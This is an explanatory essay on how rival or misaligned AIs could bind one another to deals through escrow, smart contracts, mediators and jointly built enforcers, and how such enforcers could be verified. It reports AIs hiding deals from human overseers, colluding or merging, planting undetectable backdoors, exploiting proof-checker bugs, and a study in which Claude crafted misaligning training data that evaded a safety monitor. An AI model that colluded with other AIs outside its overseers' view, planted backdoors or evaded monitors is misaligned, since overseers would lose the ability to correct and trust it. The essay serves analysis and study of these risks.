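# Jointly built enforcers, escrow and smart contracts for deals between AIs

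## Why rival AIs might need an outside enforcer

A commitment device binds someone to a course of action by making the alternatives impossible or less attractive. Examples include a house buyer's deposit and a contract that a court will enforce. Researchers in cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems and people with different goals can work together, now ask which devices could bind AI systems to deals with one another. The question matters most for systems that have little other reason to trust each other, such as rivals built by competing companies or states. It also arises for misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with those of the people they should serve.

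Two rival AIs face a commitment problem when a deal would benefit both but each would gain by breaking it later, so neither can trust it. To address this, they could jointly design an enforcer, a third AI with the task and the means to make them keep the deal. They could also place resources in escrow, beyond their own control, and lose them if they cheat. Or they could write the terms into a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds digital assets and moves them by fixed rules.

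### A deal that both want and neither can trust

Suppose two AIs, A and B, each run a group of data centres and agree to leave each other's machines alone. Each can keep the deal or break it by trying to seize what the other has. The numbers are how much each gets of whatever it values.

| | B keeps the deal | B breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the deal | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
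| A breaks the deal | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B keeps the deal, A gets 3 by keeping it and 5 by breaking it. If B breaks the deal, A gets 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. A does better by breaking the deal either way, so it does not need to guess what B will do. B is in the same position. Both therefore break the deal and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

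A conditional commitment would help. Suppose A could bind itself to keep the deal if and only if B does. B would then get 3 by keeping the deal and 1 by breaking it, so B would keep it. Talking does not help, because a promise does not change the payoffs. Better information does not help either, because even if A and B understand each other's goals perfectly, that understanding leads each to expect a breach.

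In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use the same payoffs multiplied by a thousand to model conflict between humanity and a misaligned AI. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, and that ranking is an assumption. They acknowledge that other games might fit, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. In a game where each party prefers to keep the deal as long as the other does, exchanging assurances might be enough.

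### Deals that enforce themselves

Some deals need no outside enforcer because the parties will meet again. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of another round after each one, so A and B can expect five rounds in total. Suppose also that each party keeps the deal until the other breaks it, and never keeps it after that. Keeping the deal throughout is worth 5 × 3 = 15 to A. Breaking it at once gives A 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the four expected rounds that follow, a total of 9. With these payoffs, the deal can be self-enforcing whenever the chance of another round is at least one half. Reputation extends this to changing partners, because C will refuse to deal tomorrow with a party that cheats B today.

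*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far this carries over to language models. Six model agents, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games of this general kind with instructions to maximise their own points. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates), the agents scored 7 with no mechanism, 59 with repetition and 32 with reputation. The reputation score was only 23 when agents could also see the histories of their partners' earlier partners. The agents scored highest with mechanisms that rely on something outside the players, reaching 70 with a mediator to which players could delegate their decision and 80 with contracts that attached payments to particular moves.

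The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of outside enforcement. The experiment's own software ran every mediator and carried out every contract, faithfully and at no cost, whereas rival AIs would have to build an enforcer that did this. Repetition also caught up, reaching about 99, when the researchers simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually displaced the others. Universal defection remained an equilibrium under every mechanism, since players can always turn a contract down.

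Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* that AI agents which someone can start and end at will may lack the stable reputation that long-term reciprocity needs. They had copies of the same model play a board game in which each player needs the other's chips to cross certain squares. In one version, players could promise to pay for each other's later moves, but nothing enforced these promises, so whoever paid first risked getting nothing back. The researchers then let the models negotiate contracts that the game enforced. Under one type, a player who could not make a promised payment lost its whole score. Such contracts could improve joint results beyond what ordinary trading achieved.

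### When one betrayal ends the game

Repeated dealings discourage betrayal through the threat of retaliation, but a party that has been destroyed cannot retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without what Fearon calls "an effective sheriff", they may never get that peace, however long the future they might share. In the example, suppose that A's seizure permanently destroys B and that A then collects 5 in every round. Over five expected rounds, A makes 25 by betraying B and 15 by keeping the deal, and the gap grows as the expected number of rounds increases.

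Salib and Goldstein reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming instead that a partner keeps producing gains from trade for as long as it survives. If A gains 5 once from betrayal and nothing afterwards, it does worse than if it keeps the deal and gains 15. The disagreement is over whether B is worth more to A as a trading partner or for its hardware. Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful to AIs for a long time, because even a party that is worse at everything can profitably do the work where its disadvantage is smallest. The case for trade looks weaker between two AIs that have similar skills and can each run copies of themselves on the other's chips.

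Fearon also works out when the advantage of striking first rules out peace. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. A wins a fight with probability *p*₁ if it strikes first and *p*₂ if it strikes second, and fighting costs them *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ. A will leave B alone only if A's share under the deal is at least *p*₁ − *c*ᴀ. B will leave A alone only if A's share is at most *p*₂ + *c*ʙ. When *p*₁ − *p*₂ is larger than the two costs together, no division satisfies both. With chances of 0.7 and 0.3 and costs of 0.1 each, A insists on at least 0.6 and B will concede at most 0.4, though both would still prefer some divisions to a fight. Fearon doubts that real cases are often so extreme. He notes that even in July 1914, leaders who believed strongly in the offensive did not reason this way, and he thinks first-strike advantages are more likely to narrow the range of possible deals than to eliminate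 it. It is unknown how large the advantage would be between AIs, for instance in a cyberattack.

Shifts in power cause similar trouble. If A is improving faster than B, A can promise today to accept half, but it will gain by demanding more once it is stronger. B knows this, and may prefer to fight while it still can. The deal itself can also shift power. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more. A settlement that gives B more chips could have the same effect, because the added computing power strengthens B's position in the next round of bargaining. Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism underlies all of Fearon's cases.

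### Courts and mutual inspection

People usually rely on the law to enforce large deals. Salib and Goldstein observe that under present law an AI has no rights or duties and is its maker's property, so its contracts are unenforceable at best. The threat of punishment also would not deter a misaligned AI that already expects its owner to shut it down or retrain it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, but only to support ordinary exchanges of goods and services. A pact in which each side agrees not to destroy the other would be too large for any court to enforce, and after a breach the wronged side might no longer exist to sue. Misaligned AIs also have reason to avoid courts because a lawsuit would reveal the deal to the people whose goals it might work against.

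Even if AIs had legal standing, contracts would still have their ordinary weaknesses. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that contracts leave cases uncovered and cost money to enforce, that reputation works only when players are patient and monitoring is accurate, and that mediators may pursue their own interests.

In theory, A and B could also read each other's code before they deal. *Conditional Recall* notes that this can fail because a party may be unable to inspect all of the code, or the other may alter it afterwards. A simpler approach, modelled in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), is for an AI's makers to remove its option to defect, so that its partners can rely on this without knowing what its user wants. That works only if the partners can tell which system they are facing. Two rivals that control their own hardware could each swap in a different system after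 the inspection, which is a reason to look for an enforcer outside both of them.

### Three devices and what they assume

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) count commitment devices among the external systems that shape how agents interact, much as traffic lights complement driver training. For example, they suggest that AIs that develop other AIs could use such a device to pledge not to build systems above a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as the others refrain too.

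A jointly built enforcer would be a new AI that two rival AIs design together, each watching the work to see what the system will do. They would then give it enough power to stop or punish a breach of their deal. This assumes that neither can plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour to trigger later), that both can correctly judge what they have built, and that an enforcer strong enough to overrule its makers keeps doing its job and nothing more.

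Escrow requires less than a jointly built enforcer. Each party leaves a deposit with a holder that neither controls, and loses the deposit if it breaks the deal. The deposit must be worth more than the party would gain by cheating. The parties need an honest holder and a reliable way to tell whether one of them has cheated. They must also still care about their deposits when they have the chance to cheat, and a party that expects to take everything its rival owns may not.

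A smart contract replaces the escrow holder with code. One AI can publish the terms as a program, and the other can check them before agreeing. Both rely on the code to match what they meant, and on the validators (the computers that run the blockchain, and the people or firms behind them) to keep applying it. Chan and colleagues see the main limit as the fact that many agreements depend on facts in the physical world, and a smart contract is no use for these without a reliable digital link to those facts.

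*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a design that combines elements of all three. A program called the Airlock holds the escrow and stands between an AI agent and the outside world. Before signing, both parties verify the software through attestation, in which trusted hardware signs a statement of which code it is running. The agent must then attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action keeps the contract, and the Airlock blocks any action whose proof fails. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the booking does not go through. The agency receives its 300 euros from escrow only when the agent proves that the rooms are booked and the visa granted.

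The guarantee covers even hostile agents if the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of its tools are correct. So far the construction handles only one agent under one contract, and that agent has to run inside the Airlock. An AI with its own data centres would have to agree to this, and anything it left outside could still act freely.

How useful any of these devices is therefore depends on who checks the enforcer and what the enforcer can control. If A and B do not trust each other, each must be able to verify the device itself or find a checker it trusts, and that checker may have interests too. An enforcer that controls only A's deposit can destroy it if A breaks the deal, but cannot give B back any data centres it lost.

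### The same devices strengthen threats

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to an action so that backing out is impossible or carries a penalty. A commitment is credible when others believe that the action will follow. The paper calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" because the ability can serve extortion as well as cooperation.

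In the A-and-B example, suppose that A can bind itself first, and commits to keep the deal only if B keeps it and also pays A 1.5. B gets 1.5 if it accepts and at most 1 if it refuses, so it accepts, and A ends up with 4.5. If both parties rush to bind themselves to such terms, neither can back down and each ends up with 1. Hammond and colleagues warn of commitment races of this kind. They also note that ransomware is more profitable when victims can be sure of getting their data back, and that AI-controlled weapons could make coercion more frequent if they let an actor attach credible threats to complicated demands.

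A commitment may also be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives the parties a reason to remove people from the decision. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee nuclear retaliation if its leaders were incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to stop the launch. Keeping a human operator does not guarantee that a mistaken launch will be stopped. In 2003, the crew of an automated American missile defence system had one minute to override it but trusted the system, which shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board.

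Hammond and colleagues suggest restricting where AIs may make binding commitments, designing commitments that the parties can renegotiate, and giving agents identifiers so that they can rely more on reputation. They concede that no measure will fully separate the good uses from the bad. Chan and colleagues add that, even when no one makes a threat, agents that cooperate better with each other may do so at the expense of those outside the deal, including people who are less able to use such devices.

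## How two AIs could build an enforcer together

Two programs that can read each other's code can keep a deal even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Game theorists have known this since the 1980s. AXRP's podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026) describes the set-up. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and then decides what to do. If A and B both submit the program "keep the deal if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise break it", each gets 3. If B switches to a program that breaks the deal, A's program detects the difference and also breaks the deal, so B gets 1 instead of 3.

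This works because an organiser makes sure that the submitted program is the one that plays. Rival AIs have no such organiser. In an exchange reproduced in *Proof of Collusion*, a participant called Nisan points out that an AI could present a cooperative program as its own source code, actually run on different code, and defect.

### From proving code to building a new machine

The programmer Wei Dai raised this problem in July 2008 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, in a message titled "prove your source code". Tim Freeman, another contributor, proposed that an AI could prove its code by agreeing to be replaced. A and B would jointly monitor the manufacture of a new machine, A′, and both would see which source code went into it. A would then give A′ all its resources and shut down. B would not need to know what code A had been running, because A would no longer be there to act on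 it.

Dai's message *trade or merge?*, sent two days after the first, describes a version in which the AIs build only one new machine, a successor that pursues an agreed combination of their goals. Each AI checks during construction that the successor will do so. Dai thought this much easier than verifying the code of an existing AI. An existing AI can prepare for an inspection and control what the inspector sees, but both parties watch the successor being built from scratch. One AI could still hide a flaw in the design that the other misses.

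The name for this came a year later, in the comments on *Freaky Fairness*, a 2009 post on the forum LessWrong by a user called cousin_it. Dai pointed out that proving one's code and merging with another AI need the same underlying technology, and called it "secure joint construction". Dai gave the procedure as follows:

1. A proposes a procedure for making joint decisions, B makes a counter-proposal, and they bargain until they agree.
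2. They build a new AI that runs the agreed procedure.
3. Each monitors the construction to make sure that the new AI really runs it.
4. Each transfers all its resources to the new AI.
5. Both shut down.

The bargaining may be the hardest part. *Freaky Fairness* opens with two players who can earn 6 dollars together and must split it. A standard formula, the Shapley value, pays each player according to what it adds to every group it could join, which depends on what each could earn alone. That could be measured as the most a player can guarantee itself when it chooses first, or when it chooses second. Each measure gives a different player slightly more than 3 dollars. The measures agree once players may choose their moves at random, but cousin_it found the resulting split odd as well. Dai treated bargaining as a separate problem and asked only how two AIs could carry out a deal they had already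 made.

The bargaining still affects what the new machine will do. In *trade or merge?*, the successor maximises a weighted average of the original AIs' utility functions, which measure numerically how much each AI values an outcome. In the data-centre deal from the previous section, each party gets 3 if both keep the deal, so the weighted average is 3 whatever the weights. If A seizes B's machines while B keeps the deal, A gets 5 and B gets 0, so the average is 5 times A's weight. With equal weights that is 2.5, and the successor leaves both sets of machines alone. If A's weight is 0.7, it is 3.5, and the successor would seize B's machines for A. B would have done better with no deal, so it should refuse any arrangement that gives A a weight above 0.6. A specification that lists what each party must do avoids this danger but covers fewer situations than a general goal.

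### The construction service

The steps did not satisfy cousin_it, who asked for a rigorous model consisting of a tournament and two small programs that someone could write in Python that day. The programs had to demonstrate joint construction without simply comparing source code. cousin_it asked for this because he feared "hard-to-notice mistakes when handwaving". The post itself contained such a mistake, in an algorithm that was supposed to give a stable and efficient outcome in any game where players can pay each other. In January 2011 cousin_it added a note that a reader had found the error, which left the result "way less applicable" than it had seemed.

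Dai replied by assuming a "joint secure construction service". Each player sends the service a string, and for each distinct string the service builds one machine that runs it as a program. Each player may then transfer its resources to the machine built from its string. If it does, the machine makes all of that player's moves from then on. The machines and any players that kept their resources then play the original game.

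Suppose A and B each submit a program that keeps the deal on behalf of both parties if both have transferred their resources. If only one has, the program breaks the deal on behalf of that one. The table shows the results when a party that withholds its resources then plays as well as it can for itself.

| | B transfers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |
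| A withholds | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Once A has transferred, B gets 3 by transferring too. If B holds back, the machine breaks the deal on A's behalf, and B gets 0 for keeping the deal or 1 for breaking it. Sending in a different program does not help B either, because the service would build a second machine for B, and the first machine would break the deal because B had not joined it. B can no longer take 5 by breaking the deal with a partner that is bound to keep it regardless.

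This game has more than one equilibrium, although Dai described joint transfer as its equilibrium. If B withholds and breaks the deal, A gets 1 whether it transfers or not, so "nobody transfers" is also an equilibrium. That equilibrium is fragile as long as transferring itself causes no loss, because A can't do worse by transferring and does better if B also transfers. Even a small loss makes it more stable. If transferring causes a loss of 0.2, a party that transfers alone ends up with 0.8 instead of 1, and A should transfer only if it thinks the chance that B will transfer is above 10 percent. If the loss is 1, the chance has to be above 50 percent. An AI that dismantles itself and hands over everything it owns might face a loss of that size, so A and B would want some assurance that they will transfer together.

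The rule for a failed transfer works here because breaking the deal is what A would have done anyway. For other games, Dai later suggested a more general rule: if one party fails to transfer, the new machine acts as the other would have. A party that transfers first is then no worse off for it, provided the machine can imitate that party well enough.

The service still compares source code, which cousin_it had wanted to avoid. cousin_it had joked that, read naively, cooperation by comparing code would force all future AIs to agree on whether to indent with tabs or spaces. The comparison is less of a problem in Dai's version, because A and B compare a text they have just negotiated, and neither has to prove anything about the code it runs now.

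The larger gap is that Dai assumes an honest builder. In the model, the service builds exactly the program it receives, transfers are complete, and the new machine knows for certain who has made a transfer. The model shows why two rivals would use a trustworthy builder, but not how they could get one. In the original proposals, the parties watch the factory themselves instead of relying on a service. Dai acknowledged in later discussion that the technology for this was an assumption.

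### Mediators

Game theorists study a closely related device called a mediator. *Strong Mediated Equilibrium* (Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, 2009) defines a mediator as a reliable entity that can play a game on behalf of the players but cannot force anyone to use it. Players can delegate their moves to the mediator, and the moves it makes for them can depend on who has delegated. In the data-centre deal, a mediator could keep the deal for both parties if both delegate, and break it on behalf of a party that delegates alone. This gives the same table as Dai's machine.

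Monderer and Tennenholtz looked for arrangements that no group of players could profitably abandon together. An ordinary equilibrium only requires that no single player can gain by leaving alone. The stricter test makes no difference in the two-party deal, where A and B cannot both do better than 3. It matters with three or more AIs, because two of them might leave the arrangement together to exploit the third.

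Such a mediator needs no power over players that don't delegate to it, since its only sanction is how it plays for those that do. But it must firmly control the moves delegated to it. If A can delegate its decision and then seize B's machines anyway, the delegation binds A no more than a promise would. In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, the software guaranteed that control, but language models with access to a mediator still fell well short of full cooperation. So even when a good mediator is available, some players may not use it well.

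A language model could act as the mediator, especially while the parties are still bargaining. Suppose A and B check the code and instructions of a model running on trusted hardware, then each send it, encrypted, the worst terms they would accept. The model outputs only whether a deal is possible and, if so, on what minimum terms. If no deal is possible, the hardware deletes their submissions, so a failed negotiation reveals very little. Cryptographers can already do something similar without trusting anyone, using protocols that compute an agreed function of several secret inputs. Those protocols need the function in exact mathematical form, whereas a language model could process a request such as "a pause in training, with an exception for safety research".

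This flexibility also makes the mediator easier to manipulate. A party could overstate its demands, word its submission to sway the model, or probe for the other side's secrets. If B's limit is a single number and A may try again with different demands, each yes or no can halve the range where the limit might lie, and ten answers can narrow it to about a thousandth of its original size. The parties would have to restrict repeat attempts and check that the model does not systematically favour one side, which they could not settle by reading its code. Even a perfect mediator of this kind only finds a deal, so A and B would need a separate mechanism to make them keep it.

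### Handing over everything or only the enforcement

In the procedures Freeman and Dai described, the old AIs stop acting separately. A and B could instead survive, keep most of their resources, and give an enforcer only the power to police the deal.

Full transfer removes the opportunity to cheat. The new machine holds both sets of data centres, so nobody is left to seize them and the machine does not have to detect or punish breaches. Dai expected AIs to find this very attractive, and suggested in *trade or merge?* that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single agent to gain as much as possible from cooperation.

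Full transfer makes A and B depend entirely on one design. If they leave a goal out of the specification, nobody will pursue it afterwards, and no one will be left who can correct a mistake. Full transfer also requires parties that do not mind ceasing to exist as long as something continues to pursue their goals. Some AIs may accept that, but people, companies and states could hardly do the same. If A's and B's machines are far apart, the successor also has to run as several copies, and the parties need a reason to believe that these will not diverge.

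Partial delegation puts less at stake, but the enforcer has to catch cheats. Suppose it detects a breach with probability *d* and then imposes a penalty *F*. If B keeps the deal, A gets 3 by keeping it and an expected 5 − *dF* by breaking it, so the deal holds only if *dF* is more than 2. The penalty must be above 4 if the enforcer detects half of all breaches, and above 20 if it detects a tenth of them. A penalty of 20 is more than the 15 that A would earn from five rounds of honest dealing, and A may not have that much to lose. The calculation also holds only if the enforcer can still punish A after A has seized B's machines.

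Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the detection problem for treaties between powers that have superintelligent machines. Two nuclear rivals might both gain from disarming but not do it, because each fears the other will keep a secret arsenal. Inspectors can reduce that fear, but they cost money and may steal secrets. Bostrom does not assume that superintelligence would make inspection cheaper on balance, because it would produce new ways to hide things as well as new ways to find them. Two AIs that delegate only partly to an enforcer face this uncertainty for as long as the deal lasts, while two that transfer everything face it mostly at the handover, when each has to be sure that the other has kept nothing back.

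Participants in *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a later LessWrong discussion, debate that moment at length. One suggests that the AIs build a successor in a neutral place that both can observe closely. Another objects that A could secretly build a second successor that serves only A, or could fail to shut down and strike while the joint successor is busy with its work. The first replies that the originals would not need to shut down, because the joint successor would cooperate more effectively and outcompete them. That answer is convincing only if A has kept back very little. In Dai's model a party transfers either everything or nothing, but a real AI could hand over nine tenths of its chips and hide the rest, which might be enough to win where a surprise attack can be decisive.

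The same critic argues that trusting the successor is the original problem in another form. This is partly right, since each party still has to trust something it cannot be certain about. But A no longer has to predict what B will do later, when B will have a strong incentive to cheat. Instead, A has to judge a machine it helped design, and can do so before giving anything up. Whether that is easier depends on how well the parties can examine such a machine.

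The two participants also disagree about the United Nations. One offers it as an example of an organisation that states jointly set up, fund and monitor. The other replies that the UN cannot enforce its decisions, and that its members cooperate only when it already suits them. As an analogy for partial delegation, the UN shows what happens when the founders keep nearly all the power.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) proposes a much more powerful enforcer. It suggests that people or institutions with conflicting values could together design AI systems that embody a compromise, and equip them to enforce it, with military capabilities if appropriate. The founders would continue to exist under this arrangement. They could also start cautiously, with an institution they expect to last a few decades, and strengthen it as they learn more. The proposal depends on solving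 the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue intended goals. The paper argues that such institutions are feasible but doesn't predict that anyone will build them. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast, includes a jointly designed AI of this general kind, called Consensus-1.

### What goes into the specification

Whichever form they choose, A and B have to write down what the new machine must do. A term like "Leave each other's data centres alone" leaves it unclear whether A may buy the company that supplies B's electricity, or scan B's network for weaknesses without using any. A and B also have to define who the parties are. An AI can copy itself, retrain itself or build a successor, so if the terms bind only the system that signed, A can break the deal through a new system that never agreed to it.

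The rules of evidence need as much care as the terms. The enforcer might rely on logs from the parties' machines, on its own sensors or on reports from the victim, and each party will worry about what the other could forge. The parties also have to decide how strong the proof of a breach must be. If the enforcer checks an honest party every day and wrongly finds a breach in one check out of a thousand, the chance of at least one false finding within a year is about 31 percent, assuming independent errors. Requiring stronger proof lowers that chance but lets more real breaches go undetected, so the penalty has to rise to keep *dF* above 2.

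Larger penalties do more harm when a finding is false, and they can remove the reason to stop at a small breach. If the punishment for scanning B's network is the same as for seizing it, A has nothing more to lose by seizing it after scanning it. Penalties that increase with the severity of the breach avoid the second problem, as long as the heaviest penalty still outweighs the gain from the worst breach.

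The terms will also need amending as circumstances change. Requiring both parties to consent to every change lets each block a sensible correction to extract a concession. But if the enforcer can amend the terms by itself, it rules the parties, and they have much less idea what they are agreeing to. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an institution that resists every source of change except a few that its founders endorse, such as a vote or a period of moral reflection. A and B could apply this idea by having the terms expire after a fixed period unless both renew them. But an approaching expiry date would bring back part of the original problem, because a party that expects to be stronger by then may prefer to wait.

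No list of terms will cover every case. A commenter on *Freaky Fairness* warned that a typical decision algorithm with a mistaken idea of fairness "will happily go on and do its thing without complaint". People can often sense that a rule has gone wrong and try to repair it, and the commenter thought an AI would need the same ability to be considered safe. An enforcer that follows its terms to the letter would lack this safeguard in cases the terms handle badly.

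*AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing the founders' intentions in AI minds as well as in written rules. Before the enforcer starts work, an AI would study what the agreement is for and question the founders at length about difficult cases. The institution would then preserve a copy of that AI. When something unforeseen happened, it would start the copy in its original state, explain the situation and ask for a judgment. The copy would not have drifted from the original purpose, because it would have had no experiences since the institution stored it. Written rules preserve much less of what their writers intended, just as nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a technology they never saw.

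The explanation could bias the judgment, so the institution could start several copies, brief them differently, let some advise on how to brief the others, and have them all discuss the case. It could also take a majority vote to reduce random errors. If each judge independently errs in 10 percent of cases, a majority of three errs in 2.8 percent and a majority of five in about 0.9 percent. But copies of one mind are far from independent, and they will all repeat any misunderstanding they had when the institution stored them. Voting would also not protect B if A had planted a backdoor in the original.

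When the copies cannot agree, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that a sufficiently conservative institution could settle for an outcome that is worse than the best available but not catastrophic. In the data-centre deal, the enforcer might freeze the disputed machines until both parties accept a new term. A and B would have to choose that default carefully in advance, because a party that benefits from a freeze has a reason to create disputes the enforcer cannot resolve.

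## Checking what the enforcer will do

B can watch every step of the enforcer's construction and still not know how the finished machine will behave. Each party has the same incentive to make the enforcer secretly favour it. In the data-centre deal, if A plants a backdoor that makes the enforcer overlook A's breaches but still punish B's, A breaks the deal and gets 5, while B keeps it to avoid the penalty and gets 0.

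Neither party needs certainty to sign. If the probability that A has planted such a backdoor is *p*, B expects 3(1 − *p*) from the deal and gets 1 without it, so B should sign as long as *p* is below two thirds. If B could get 2.5 without a deal, say by guarding its machines well, *p* would have to be below one sixth.

How much an inspection lowers *p* depends on how skilled the inspector is compared with whoever hid the flaw. If B starts with *p* at 50 percent and its inspection would catch nine backdoors in ten, finding nothing lowers *p* to 9 percent. If A is so much more capable that B would catch only one in ten, finding nothing lowers *p* only to 47 percent. A weaker party therefore needs a method that works without outwitting the stronger one. One exists for enforcers written as ordinary code, but the options for trained neural networks are much worse.

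### Proving what code will do

Formal verification means stating in mathematical language what a program must do and proving that it does this for every input. People or AIs write the proof in a proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, and a small part of that software, the kernel, checks each step. Suppose the specification requires the enforcer to penalise a party exactly when two of three sensors report an intrusion by that party. Testing could easily miss a secret password that exempts party A, because the testers would have to guess it. A proof that the enforcer meets the specification rules out such a password, because the proof covers every input.

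The method suits unequal parties because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A can write the code and the proof, and B only has to run the checker. B can also refuse any component that comes without a proof. Writing proofs used to be a serious obstacle, but AI has reduced the work involved. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes lean-zip, a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and verified on their own.

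The post also reports an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the theorems and documentation to hide that the code was verified, then had a Claude agent attack it. In about 106 million test runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a way to crash the code that reads archive files, which no proof covered. It also found a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on and the proofs assume is correct.

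If A wanted to hide a flaw in a verified enforcer, it would look for parts that the proofs don't cover. B therefore needs to know which components have proofs and what those proofs assume, such as that the operating system and the compiler, which translates the code for the machine, work correctly. Engineers have formally verified a compiler and the core of an operating system, so B can rely on far fewer unproven assumptions. B must still trust the chips, because a proof about code offers no protection if A has tampered with them.

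### When the specification misses the point

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may differ from what the parties wanted. One of lean-zip's main theorems is that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A "compressor" that left every file unchanged would also satisfy that theorem. Similarly, an enforcer that never punished anyone would satisfy the rule "never punish an innocent party".

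The gaps in a real deal would be harder to see. Suppose the specification defines an attack on B's data centres as an unauthorised login. A could cut off B's electricity instead, and the enforcer would correctly do nothing. If A is more capable than B, it has an advantage, because it can notice a gap that B has missed and propose the definition that contains it. The proof that the enforcer follows the specification would still be valid, and B might trust the enforcer more because of it.

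B can test the specification separately from the code. It could have its own AI play A's part and search for the most damaging action that the terms permit. B could also write a second specification without consulting A and ask for a proof that the two specifications always give the same result. Any difference would show them where to negotiate. Neither exercise would reveal a danger that B's side cannot imagine. Mathematicians can compare a formal statement with a theorem they already know well, but a new deal between AIs has no such reference.

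### Errors in the proof checker

A checker has a soundness error if it accepts a proof of something false. Even one such error is serious, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. A party that could make the checker accept a contradiction could use it to certify any enforcer.

In 2026 Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search proof assistants for bugs and found seven soundness errors in Rocq. The search found none in Lean's official kernel, though it found lesser faults, including valid proofs that the kernel rejected. The developers fixed the bugs, but people have since found others. Red Hat (2026) lists a later Rocq flaw that let users prove a contradiction without any unsafe settings. Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions did not reveal the problem.

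Lean's kernel has also had soundness errors. According to release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, so the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs was safe. Six days later, Lean fixed a different error that could defeat that procedure.

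The usual remedy is to check each proof with several programs written independently by different people. A false proof then has to exploit an error in every one of them. De Moura's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) describes a proof that did this. With AI assistance, Ramana Kumar produced a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. It passed both Lean's official kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both by placing an expression that the older nanoda wrongly accepted where the official kernel failed to inspect it.

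De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date. Checkers can also be less independent than their number suggests. A third program, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its developers carried over that part of the design. A fourth, Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*, began as a modified copy of nanoda. These four checkers might offer little more protection than two against an error in code they inherited.

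B could also write a checker that it never shows to A, so that A could not tailor a false proof to the checker's bugs. A would not have to trust this checker, because B could use it only to refuse the deal, which B is free to do anyway. The drawback is that new checkers sometimes reject valid proofs. In the Arena's tests, sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid cases but accepted only 100 of the 102 valid ones. Rejecting a valid proof would delay B, which is less serious than accepting a false one and possibly losing its data centres.

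The software around the kernel matters too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof of that theorem as correct because of a bug outside the kernel, in a function that extracts pieces of text. Developers have generally fixed such errors quickly, and had a repair for the Collatz bug ready an hour after the report. Still, a party with better AI may find the next error first and keep it secret. B can recheck an old proof after an error becomes public, but by then the enforcer may already be in charge.

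### Why trained enforcers are harder to check

The parties might still prefer a neural network, because many terms require judgment to apply. For example, a network could assess whether buying B's electricity supplier breaks the spirit of a promise to leave B's machines alone, which a fixed rule might not cover.

The code that runs a network is short, and B could verify it, but the network's behaviour depends on its weights, often billions of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. A preference for A would not appear in any line of code and could be spread across many weights that look unremarkable. Researchers can prove narrow facts about some networks, for example that tiny changes to a given image will not alter the label the network gives it. To prove that a network judges disputes fairly, A and B would first need a formal definition of a fair judgment. If they had one that they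 could compute, they could write it as ordinary code and would have much less need for the network.

B also cannot count on a general test that always finds a backdoor if there is one. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. The planter holds a secret key and can use it to change the model's answer to almost any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, a tester who can only submit inputs cannot find even one where the altered model and a clean one differ. For certain simple kinds of network, the backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and training data. These proofs concern specially built backdoors and do not show that every backdoor in a large language model is undetectable.

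Another option is to check the enforcer's training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this safeguard at Anthropic in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned but would pass a monitor similar to those the company uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

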